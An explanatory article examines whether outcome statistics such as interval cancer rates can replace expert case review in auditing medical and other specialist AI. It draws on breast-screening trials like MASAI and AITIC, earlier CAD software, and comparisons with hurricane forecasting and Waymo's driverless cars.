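# Can Outcome Statistics Replace Expert Case Review in Auditing Specialist AI?

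## What does it mean to audit an AI by its outcomes?

To audit a medical AI is to check the answers it has already given and find out how many were wrong. For AI systems that read scans, the two main methods are to have experts read the same scans again or to have analysts count the patients' later outcomes. Most of the evidence on counting outcomes comes from breast screening, because health services X-ray large numbers of healthy women at fixed intervals and cancer registries record the tumours that doctors find later.

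An AI scores a screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) as low risk even though it shows a small tumour, and the woman gets a letter with a normal result. A radiologist might re-read the image that same week, notice the tumour and have the clinic call her back. If nobody re-reads it, she might find a lump 18 months later. After a biopsy confirms cancer, an analyst who matches registry entries to screening records counts her case among the cancers that followed a normal result.

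The radiologist is doing case-level review, in which a skilled person examines the same case the AI judged and forms an independent judgement. The analyst is doing outcome-based monitoring, which means judging the AI by tracking statistics on what later happens to the cases it handled.

Outcome tracking and expert review identify the same mistake here, but they often disagree. In England, about 3 in every 1,000 screened women develop a cancer between one screen and the next, according to the National Health Service (NHS) guidance *Breast screening* (2024). When readers go back to those women's earlier mammograms, about 80% show no visible cancer, 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them, and only 7% show something most readers would have caught. A count of later cancers therefore includes many that no reader could have seen. A reviewer may also flag a shadow that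 never develops into cancer. Because one late diagnosis is weak evidence about an AI, outcome-based monitoring has to use rates over thousands of cases.

In both kinds of audit, somebody must decide what counts as the right answer. Researchers used to call the basis for that decision the "gold standard", but many now prefer "reference standard". *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the change to doubts about how authoritative such standards are. In case-level review, the reference standard is the opinion of another expert or a panel. In outcome-based monitoring, it is usually a pathologist's report for women who had a biopsy and, for everyone else, the absence of a cancer diagnosis within a set period.

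### From mammogram to diagnosis

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every examination, a practice called double reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes the German version. A radiographer takes four images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the case suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If it still looks suspicious after that, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests.

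Those tests sort the real cancers from the false alarms. English clinics use what the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* calls triple assessment: more imaging, a physical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy. Under the NHS's *Breast screening care pathway* (2025), women with cancer go on to treatment, and women whose tests are normal or benign return to routine screening, as do women whose mammograms raised no suspicion. The next invitation comes after three years in England and one and a half to two years in Sweden.

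An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. This is the outcome that matters most for judging missed cases, but countries count it differently. England uses a window of 36 months and includes only invasive tumours in the rate. The Swedish trial that supplies the numbers below used two years. Kam, Guillaume and colleagues (2026), in *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, reviewed 26 European studies and found that definitions varied widely, so rates from different countries cannot be compared directly. The definition also excludes some missed cancers. A slow-growing tumour that a reader misses may cause no symptoms before the next round, and when the next mammogram reveals it, it is recorded as a success of screening.

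### Accuracy in a group of 10,000 women

Realistic figures come from the control group of MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in screening. Radiologists screened these 52,872 women by ordinary double reading, without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 1,027 recalls and 262 cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the interval cancers, 1.76 per 1,000 women. Scaled to 10,000 women and rounded, the results look like this:

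| | Cancer (at screening or within two years) | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 145 | 195 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,787 | 9,805 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers caught (50 of 68, or about 74%). Specificity is the share of healthy women whom they correctly did not recall (9,787 of 9,932, or 98.5%). The positive predictive value is the chance that a recalled woman has cancer (50 in 195, or 26%), so roughly three in four recalls are false alarms. The negative predictive value is the chance that a woman given the all-clear is free of cancer (9,787 in 9,805, or 99.8%).

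The negative predictive value of 99.8% is nearly useless for an audit, because cancer is so rare in a screened population that a reader who recalled nobody would still score 99.3%. If a fault doubled the misses from 18 to 36 and left the false alarms unchanged, sensitivity would fall from 74% to 47%, but the negative predictive value would fall only to 99.6%.

The results for the table's two rows also become available at different times. Clinics know within weeks which of the 195 recalled women have cancer. On the day of the screen, though, they cannot tell the 18 women with a missed or still-developing cancer from the other 9,787. That takes two years of follow-up, plus the registry's delay. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022. Its recall and detection figures for the full group appeared in February 2025, and its interval cancer figures in January 2026.

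Experts can review the cases in the bottom row straight away, but the yield is low because only about one in 545 of those women has a cancer to find. If the English proportions held in Sweden (a rough assumption, given the longer English interval), re-reading all 9,805 examinations would turn up one plain miss and perhaps two subtle ones. That estimate applies to examinations two radiologists have already read. Where an AI has cleared the images alone, the number of visible misses could be higher or lower, and the audit is meant to find out which.

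### Structure, process and outcome

The choice between checking the work and checking the results is older than AI auditing. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), Avedis Donabedian sorted the ways of judging medical care into structure, process and outcome, terms that health care researchers still use. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is how clinicians deliver care, including whether they gathered the right information, had grounds for the diagnosis and carried out procedures competently. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

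For an AI that reads mammograms, structure would cover the validation studies a hospital asks for before purchase, the software version and the X-ray machines that supply the images. Case-level review belongs to process. Donabedian describes it as a way of verifying medical records, in which competent judges re-examine the films, tracings and slides behind a diagnostic report. One such review found that a hospital's pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, in 60 to 65% of tissue scrapings when the true figure was between 5 and 8%. Survival statistics would be unlikely to expose an error of that kind.

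Someone reviewing a doctor's work can judge the reasoning, and may find it sound even when the answer was wrong. An image-reading AI typically gives a reviewer much less to go on. The system in the MASAI trial gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and, for the higher scores, marked suspicious areas, so a reviewer of such a system is mostly checking its answers.

Outcome-based monitoring falls under Donabedian's category of outcome, though some of the measures analysts track fall between process and outcome. Donabedian saw care as a chain in which each result is also a means to the next, and he classed intermediate results, which he called procedural end points, as process. The recall rate (the share of screened women called back) and the cancer detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened) are intermediate results. They are available early but don't directly measure what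 patients care about.

Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of the quality of care, so people who want to audit AI by results can fairly cite him, but he also described the limits of outcomes as a measure. Many things other than care affect an outcome, and a fair comparison has to hold them constant. Some outcomes appear too late to be used in the appraisal. A bad outcome figure also does not show where the fault lies. He considered judgements of process less stable and less final, but thought they may be closer to the question of whether medicine "is properly practiced". All of these points apply to AI with very little change.

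### Supplement, trigger or replacement

People who favour auditing by outcomes may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that outcome statistics are a useful supplement to expert case review. Few would object. Even a slow and noisy statistic adds something when the audit doesn't depend on it alone. The NHS programme already calculates its sensitivity and specificity every year from interval cancers and other screening data.

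A stronger claim is that outcomes should determine which cases experts review, instead of having them review cases across the board. England does this for individual cancers. Under the *Breast screening* guidance, at least two reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms after an interval cancer. They read them independently, without seeing the images taken at diagnosis, and only then check whether anything they noticed matches the site of the tumour. If all of them agree that the cancer was obvious, the service must record a safety incident and follow the rules on openness with the patient.

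Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, proposed a trigger for investigating a whole AI system. Hospital staff would plot a summary of the AI's performance over time on a control chart, a graph with limits that mark the normal range of variation. When the line crosses a limit, the hospital looks for the root cause with help from clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and the developer. In their simulation of a system that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure, the alarm came only five patients after the fault began, but the simulation assumed that every patient's true result was available. The scheme still needs people who can work out what went wrong.

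The strongest claim is that outcome statistics can replace expert review. Nobody would routinely re-read what the AI has read. Analysts would watch interval cancers, biopsy results and reported injuries, and the AI would pass as long as the numbers stayed within bounds. This is the claim at issue here, and it requires far better outcome data than the other two because no reviewers would be there to catch a problem the statistics missed. The outcomes must exist, arrive in time, be numerous enough to reveal a decline, and let analysts attribute that decline to the AI rather than to a change in the women it screened. The English practice of re-reading interval cancers is good evidence that outcomes can direct expert attention, but not that they can replace experts, since experts do the re-reading.

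### Why the question arises now

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (2026), a study from the Norwegian programme, reports a global shortage of radiologists, which double reading worsens by requiring two for each examination. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) cites a 60% rise in workload among more than 35,000 academic radiologists between 2008 and 2020, while the number of trainees has not kept up with the number of scans. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images.

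AI has become good enough that a human check no longer looks like an obvious improvement. *ESR Essentials* (2025), from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test cases, working alone and without the earlier mammograms that radiologists normally consult. Test cases can overstate how well a system performs, and the society adds that AI did about as well as the original readers, not better, on consecutive women from real screening programmes. *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026), published by ICT&Health, reports on a study of Google's system in more than 175,000 women in the UK, which found accuracy comparable to radiologists' and in some cases higher. If the AI is the better reader, a reviewer who disagrees with it may well be wrong.

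The third reason is that some programmes have begun to test workflows in which no human sees some of the images. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at practically every woman's mammogram, but the AI cut readings by 44% by sorting examinations into those that needed one reader and those that needed two. In AITIC, a prospective Spanish trial, the AI cleared about two-thirds of examinations without a radiologist reading them, as Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026). *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) models a programme in which AI reads with no human first reader. Whoever runs a programme chooses how many cases go unread by setting the risk score below which the AI may clear a case, so *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) treats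 the saving in workload as a setting rather than a property of the technology.

Double reading includes case-level review, because a second radiologist checks the first on every examination. There is no such check when an AI clears a case, meaning that it calls the case normal and no human then examines it. If an AI clears 6,500 of 10,000 mammograms, re-reading every cleared case would take 6,500 readings, which is the work the AI was meant to save. Radiologists who read far fewer images may also lose some of the skill that review depends on. To still reduce the workload, a programme can have experts re-read a sample of the cleared cases, or it can wait and count the cancers diagnosed later.

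## When is an outcome a better judge than an expert?

Re-reading a sample of AI-cleared cases gives an answer within days, but that answer is another reader's opinion, which can be unreliable. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, cite studies in which different clinicians judged the same patient differently in 30 to 50% of cases. When a single clinician judged the same patient twice, the verdicts differed in 20 to 30% of cases. Diagnostic habits also vary between countries and change from one generation of doctors to the next. Abramoff and colleagues put ophthalmologists' sensitivity at only 33 or 34% for the eye examination that people with diabetes need.

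Those rates do not apply to mammography. Because cancer is so rare in screening, two readers will call nearly every image normal and therefore agree most of the time. Their disagreements fall mainly on the few suspicious images, which are the ones that matter in an audit.

Expert error also limits what an accurate AI can score when it is graded against the expert's answers. Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases, an AI does so in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%), so the AI scores 86%. A perfect AI would score 90%, and one that made exactly the same mistakes as the expert would score 100%.

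A panel of experts makes fewer mistakes than one expert, so it sets a higher limit on the performance an audit can measure. If an AI agrees with the panel more often than individual doctors do, that is fair evidence that it is better than those doctors. But this comparison cannot show that the AI is better than the panel, and if every member learned the same mistaken rule, a vote will not correct it.

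Developers mostly test against labels from human graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to measure the accuracy of eye-imaging AI. The right answers typically came from people grading the same images that the AI received. Of the datasets, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The number of graders was not specified for the rest.

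### A ranking of reference standards

Abramoff and colleagues sort reference standards into four levels of rigour. The weakest, Level IV, includes the opinion of a single reader. Level III is a vote or consensus among several experts who look at the same type of image as the AI. At Level II, an independent reading centre grades the images and publishes figures on its consistency. Level I is the clinical outcome, such as loss of vision, or a measurement validated against that outcome.

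The second half of the Level I definition also allows expert reading if the experts use a "prognostic standard", a way of grading disease that earlier studies have tied to what later happens to patients. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a trial of an AI for diabetic eye disease, three retinal specialists graded each image and the majority decided. Their verdict counted as Level I because they used a prognostic standard. According to *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms*, large clinical trials had shown that the grading systems for diabetic eye disease correlate strongly with patients' vision.

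Abramoff and colleagues think such a scale has some advantages over the outcome itself. Donabedian's warnings about outcomes apply to chronic eye disease, where loss of sight may come years later and can result from poor treatment even when the AI detected the disease correctly. For retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, they call a Level I standard ethically impossible, because collecting one could mean leaving treatable babies untreated. Abramoff has financial ties to Digital Diagnostics, which makes AI for eye examinations, and a demanding standard can benefit a company that has already met it. The reasoning doesn't depend on that interest, however, and it supports using outcomes to set a standard more strongly than using them to check every patient routinely.

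### Doctors' decisions about heart attacks

Outcomes are most valuable when a whole profession may be making the same mistake. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used outcomes to audit emergency doctors, who must decide which patients to test for a newly blocked coronary artery. A missed blockage can kill, but the definitive test costs tens of thousands of dollars and can itself cause kidney failure or a stroke, so doctors cannot test everyone.

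The data covered 246,265 visits to a large, top-ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. An algorithm used up to 16,405 facts available when each patient arrived to predict whether a test would find a blockage. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the predictions only to sort patients into groups by risk, then judged the doctors' decisions in each group by what happened to the patients afterward.

For patients who had a test, the outcome was whether they later received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. Overall, 14.6% did, ranging from about 1% in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. The average cost of testing, $89,714 per year of life saved, looked reasonable, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

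Untested patients were harder to assess because nobody knew what a test would have found, a gap that causes verification bias. The algorithm's predictions implied about ten times as many blockages among high-risk untested patients as doctors had found in the tested ones, which was implausible. Doctors had information that the algorithm lacked, including the patient's appearance and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

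So Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart damage in the 30 days after the visit. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of such events reaches 2%. In the small, highest-risk group of untested patients, the rate was 15.6%.

The doctors might have recognized the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers excluded everyone who had been given an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the highest-risk patients who remained, 4.3% had a serious event.

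Some triage teams happened to send more patients for testing than others, so the study also compared shifts. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to survival across all patients, but among high-risk patients it cut deaths over the following year by about a third.

Expert review would probably have missed much of this. A simple model with 49 variables fitted the doctors' choices better than a more complex one did, while the best model of actual risk needed 224. The doctors also gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A colleague reviewing the chart of a high-risk patient without chest pain might well have applied the same rule of thumb and approved the decision not to test.

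But the audit needed a risk model as well as a count of bad outcomes, because the average value of testing did not show the wasted tests or the missed patients. The true rates of bad outcomes may also have been higher than recorded, because apart from deaths, the count included only events for which patients returned to the same health system.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

The same two researchers and three colleagues applied a related idea to knee X-rays in 2021. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

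The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, rather than the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 images and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and other patients, while the network's score accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently showed signs of painful damage that the standard grade left out. If the team had judged the network by its agreement with the radiologists, they would have counted its most useful departures from their grades as errors.

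This is weaker evidence than the heart-attack study. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the standard grade, and the team could not say which features of the knee it relied on. The study did not test whether patients would do better if surgeons used the new score. It also recorded pain alongside the X-ray rather than later, so pain is an outcome only in the sense that patients report it themselves and it does not depend on the opinion of whoever reads the X-ray.

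### When outcomes are enough

Both studies analyzed old records. An audit of an AI in use has to flag problems while the AI is still making decisions, and harm builds up until the audit flags them.

Suppose an AI handles *n* cases a week and a fault adds *e* errors per case, each doing an amount of harm *h*. Analysts need *t* weeks of faulty cases before the extra errors stand out from chance, and each outcome takes *d* weeks to appear. The harm done before anyone can act is then roughly:

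*n* × *e* × *h* × (*t* + *d*)

In an example with invented figures, an AI handles 1,000 cases a week and makes one extra error per 1,000 cases, and a clear signal requires 20 extra errors. The AI makes about 21 extra errors before the signal is clear if outcomes arrive within a week, and about 124 if they take two years.

Outcomes can replace expert review only if this total stays small. Outcomes must arrive quickly, and errors must cause bad outcomes often enough for analysts to notice a change. A programme with many cases can shorten *t*, the time needed to notice a change, but not *d*, the delay before outcomes arrive.

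The formula also assumes that the count reflects the AI's errors. This requires every case to have an outcome, whatever the AI decided. In the heart-attack study, the untested patients had no test result, so the researchers had to find another measure. The outcome must also be independent of the AI. If a doctor knows the AI's answer when making the final diagnosis, the audit partly compares the AI with itself.

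The remaining term is *h*, the harm from each error. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings, though he was discussing how to train AI, not how to audit it. In a low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions matters very much, so developers can let the AI act, look at the results and correct it. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do damage that later correction cannot undo. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on the idea, describes developers who keep retraining an AI on data that may be one to three months old, in a setting where any single action can do only limited harm.

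In medicine, the classification depends on whose losses count. One missed tumour barely changes a screening programme's results, but it may be disastrous for the woman who has it. Relying on outcomes alone means accepting that some patients will be harmed before the programme detects a fault, and the formula roughly estimates how many.

Christiano also warned that decisions with low individual stakes are not necessarily safe as a whole, because things can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. Outcome statistics protect against this only if someone is already measuring whatever is getting worse.

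### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting meets nearly all of these conditions. Every three-day hurricane forecast can be checked against the storm's actual path three days later, and the model has no influence on the storm. Hurricanes are fairly rare, but forecasters issue many predictions for each one. Google DeepMind also uses its hurricane model for everyday weather, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), so the developers get feedback all year.

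With feedback this fast, a new model can earn trust quickly. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that new models usually take years to refine, but by the end of that season DeepMind's was already one of the best at predicting storms' paths and strength. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

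In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm proves little, but it adds to a record that anyone can check without asking meteorologists whether they agree with the model's reasoning.

Forecasting does not meet the condition that single errors be tolerable, because one bad forecast can leave people in the path of a storm. The center can judge from outcomes how good the model is in general, but it still relies on its specialists to guard against the occasional forecast that goes badly wrong. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP, eNCA's source, that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one cycle to the next. Specialists decide which models best fit a given storm and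 blend them.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also look well suited to an audit by outcomes. Crashes are discovered quickly, and those that cause injuries are common enough to count, although deaths are so rare that measuring them takes hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of who was at fault, it reports 841 fewer that caused injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on comparing its cars with a fair choice of human drivers.

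On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describe what led to the decision. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

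These incursions could not have shown up in the crash rate, because a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries. Waymo had also told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed freeway work zones. If one of those had injured a worker, the company's total would have risen from about 185 injury crashes to about 186.

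Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, made changes, and gradually restored the service from late July. When cars entered another closure in November, the department concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked. A crash rate averaged over years of driving gives almost no evidence of whether a particular fix worked.

That average may be a poor guide to safety on freeways. Waymo's safety hub compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, and the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. Performance in city traffic is weak evidence of how a car will behave at freeway speed near people working on the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another problem with Sataua. The software keeps changing, so many of the miles in the statistics may reflect a different system from the one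 now on the road. Fast outcomes are of limited use if the AI changes before enough of them accumulate.

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. The restriction could even cause some injuries, if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. But the department objected to a specific, recurring error, which people recognised by looking at what individual cars had done and judging it unsafe even though no harm followed. That is much closer to case-level review than to outcome-based monitoring. Waymo could now track the rate of incursions per closure its cars encounter, but someone first had to look at individual incidents to know that this rate was worth tracking.

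## What have outcomes shown about AI in breast screening?

American clinics adopted an earlier generation of mammogram-reading software in the late 1990s because it had performed well in tests with radiologists. Years later, data from cancer registries showed that it had done little or no good. Outcome studies of today's AI are arriving sooner and their results look better, but radiologists were still reading the images in all the large studies.

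### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether each one matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) approved a CAD system called ImageChecker in June 1998, saying it could reduce the number of women diagnosed late because of a missed abnormality. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* cited studies in which the device raised radiologists' detection from about 80 to almost 88 cancers in 100.

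In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

Reviews of individual cases kept supporting computer-aided detection (CAD) software. In *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), the Radiological Society of North America publicised a review in which researchers ran CAD on old mammograms from women whose cancers two readers had missed. The software marked 71% of the tumours on mammograms taken at least a year before diagnosis. But a mark on a tumour helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Even on an optimistic estimate, a radiologist using CAD would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer among 1,000 women.

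A 2007 study tested computer-aided detection (CAD) against outcomes, using 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during that time. Afterwards, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsy rate rose by 20%, while cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could explain the increase. The researchers estimated that it would take about 750,000 mammograms to determine the effect on sensitivity.

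Those mammograms were mostly on film, and the radiologists were new to CAD. A second analysis, published in 2015, addressed both problems with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the rates of cancer diagnosed within a year of a negative screen were 0.76 and 0.62 per 1,000. Chance could account for both differences. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD, perhaps because they looked less carefully at areas the software had left unmarked. The researchers advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

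Neither analysis was a randomised trial, and a critic of this kind of study argued that comparing sensitivities can make CAD look worse than it is. If CAD finds a slow-growing tumour early, the tumour counts as a cancer in the CAD group. Without CAD, the same tumour might be found only after follow-up has ended, so it wouldn't count as a miss. This is a fair point about sensitivity, but it doesn't apply to the detection rate, which can be measured without follow-up and didn't improve with CAD either.

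Outcome data therefore corrected a mistake that case-level review had encouraged, but slowly. The first large registry analysis appeared nine years after approval, and the second after 17. By 2012, radiologists were using CAD on 83% of the consortium's screening mammograms, and the country was spending more than $400 million a year on it.

### The MASAI trial

CAD looked for features that engineers had specified, whereas current systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. The Swedish MASAI trial began testing one of these systems in April 2021 and reported its interval cancer results in January 2026, less than five years later.

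The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the software sent about 90% of the AI group's examinations to one reader instead of two.

The MASAI trial reported detection rates first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for the full trial, an increase of 29%. The extra cancers could be dangerous tumours caught early or harmless ones that would never have caused trouble. Catching dangerous tumours early should leave fewer to appear between screens, so the rate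 of these interval cancers helps to distinguish the two possibilities. MASAI used that rate as its primary outcome.

Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to 82 and 93 interval cancers.

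MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers using this design decide beforehand how much worse the new method can be and still be acceptable. In MASAI, this margin was 20%. A 20% rise over the control group's rate would mean 2.11 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 35 more for every 100,000 screened.

The researchers then calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. The new method passes if the whole range lies on the acceptable side of the margin. In MASAI, the AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end had to be below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, the data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers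 to an 18% rise.

A trial of this size was very unlikely to pass unless the AI group did somewhat better than the control group. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the ratio would have been 1, but the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34, so AI-supported screening would have failed the test despite matching double reading.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. It had 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced against 48, and 43 outside the least aggressive common subtype against 59. Headlines such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* are based on these numbers. All three differences favour the AI group, which is encouraging, but the categories overlap heavily and each difference is small enough to be due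 to chance.

The difference in sensitivity was clearer, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of that gain came from extra cancers found at screening, about 338 in the AI group and 262 in the control group, as calculated from the percentages. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Counting interval cancers too, there were about 420 cancers with AI and 355 without, although random assignment should have made the women's underlying risk nearly the same. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen without AI, and some may never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many are of each kind.

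For an audit, the main limitation of MASAI is that at least one radiologist read each examination. If the AI gave a visible tumour a low score but the radiologist caught it, the trial counted the cancer as screen-detected, and the AI's mistake did not raise the interval cancer rate. The trial is good evidence about radiologists working with the software, but it does not show what would have happened if the software had worked alone.

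The researchers may be able to get closer to that with data they already have. Kristina Lång of Lund University, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnie about plans to run the same AI on the control group's images (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). Those women had ordinary double reading, so the researchers could count how many of their cancers, including the interval cancers, the AI would have scored as low risk.

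The result also may not hold in other programmes. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* notes that MASAI used one reading centre, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and experienced radiologists.

### The AITIC trial

AITIC, a Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, came closer to testing AI on its own. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 attending routine screening in Córdoba. Some had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. Transpara, an AI system, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations that scored 7 or below were counted as normal without a human reading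 them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found significantly more cancers. But recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's 5% margin, so the strategy did not show non-inferiority on recall. Allegretto mistakenly reported that it did. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found about 30 more cancers.

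AITIC used a paired design, in which every examination goes through both strategies. Comparing the strategies on the same women avoids the noise that differences between groups add to other studies. CAD researchers had also used this design. In the English trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 28 of every 30 women had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with CAD.

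In AITIC, the pairing meant that two radiologists still read every examination, including the 19,917 that the AI had cleared. They found 11 cancers among the cleared examinations, or about one in 1,800. Case-level review therefore found all the known misses among AI-cleared cases, and it took nearly 40,000 readings.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, compares those 11 missed cancers in AI-cleared cases with 54 missed without AI. The comparison is uneven because the 54 are all the cancers that only the AI strategy found, while the 11 are part of the 24 that only standard double reading found. The other 13 were in cases that radiologists had read with the AI's help. The AI strategy still comes out ahead when all 24 are counted.

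ScreenPoint Medical also reports that 91% of the cancers the AI missed, evidently 10 of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. The company infers that the tumours were subtle, which is probably right. The figure also means that a single reviewer checking all the cleared cases would have found only about six of the 11. There may also have been cancers that both readers missed.

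Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. Based on the workload figures for each type of imaging, the AI missed about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to be sure of the difference, but it is large enough to be worth checking before the AI is allowed to clear tomosynthesis examinations without a human reader.

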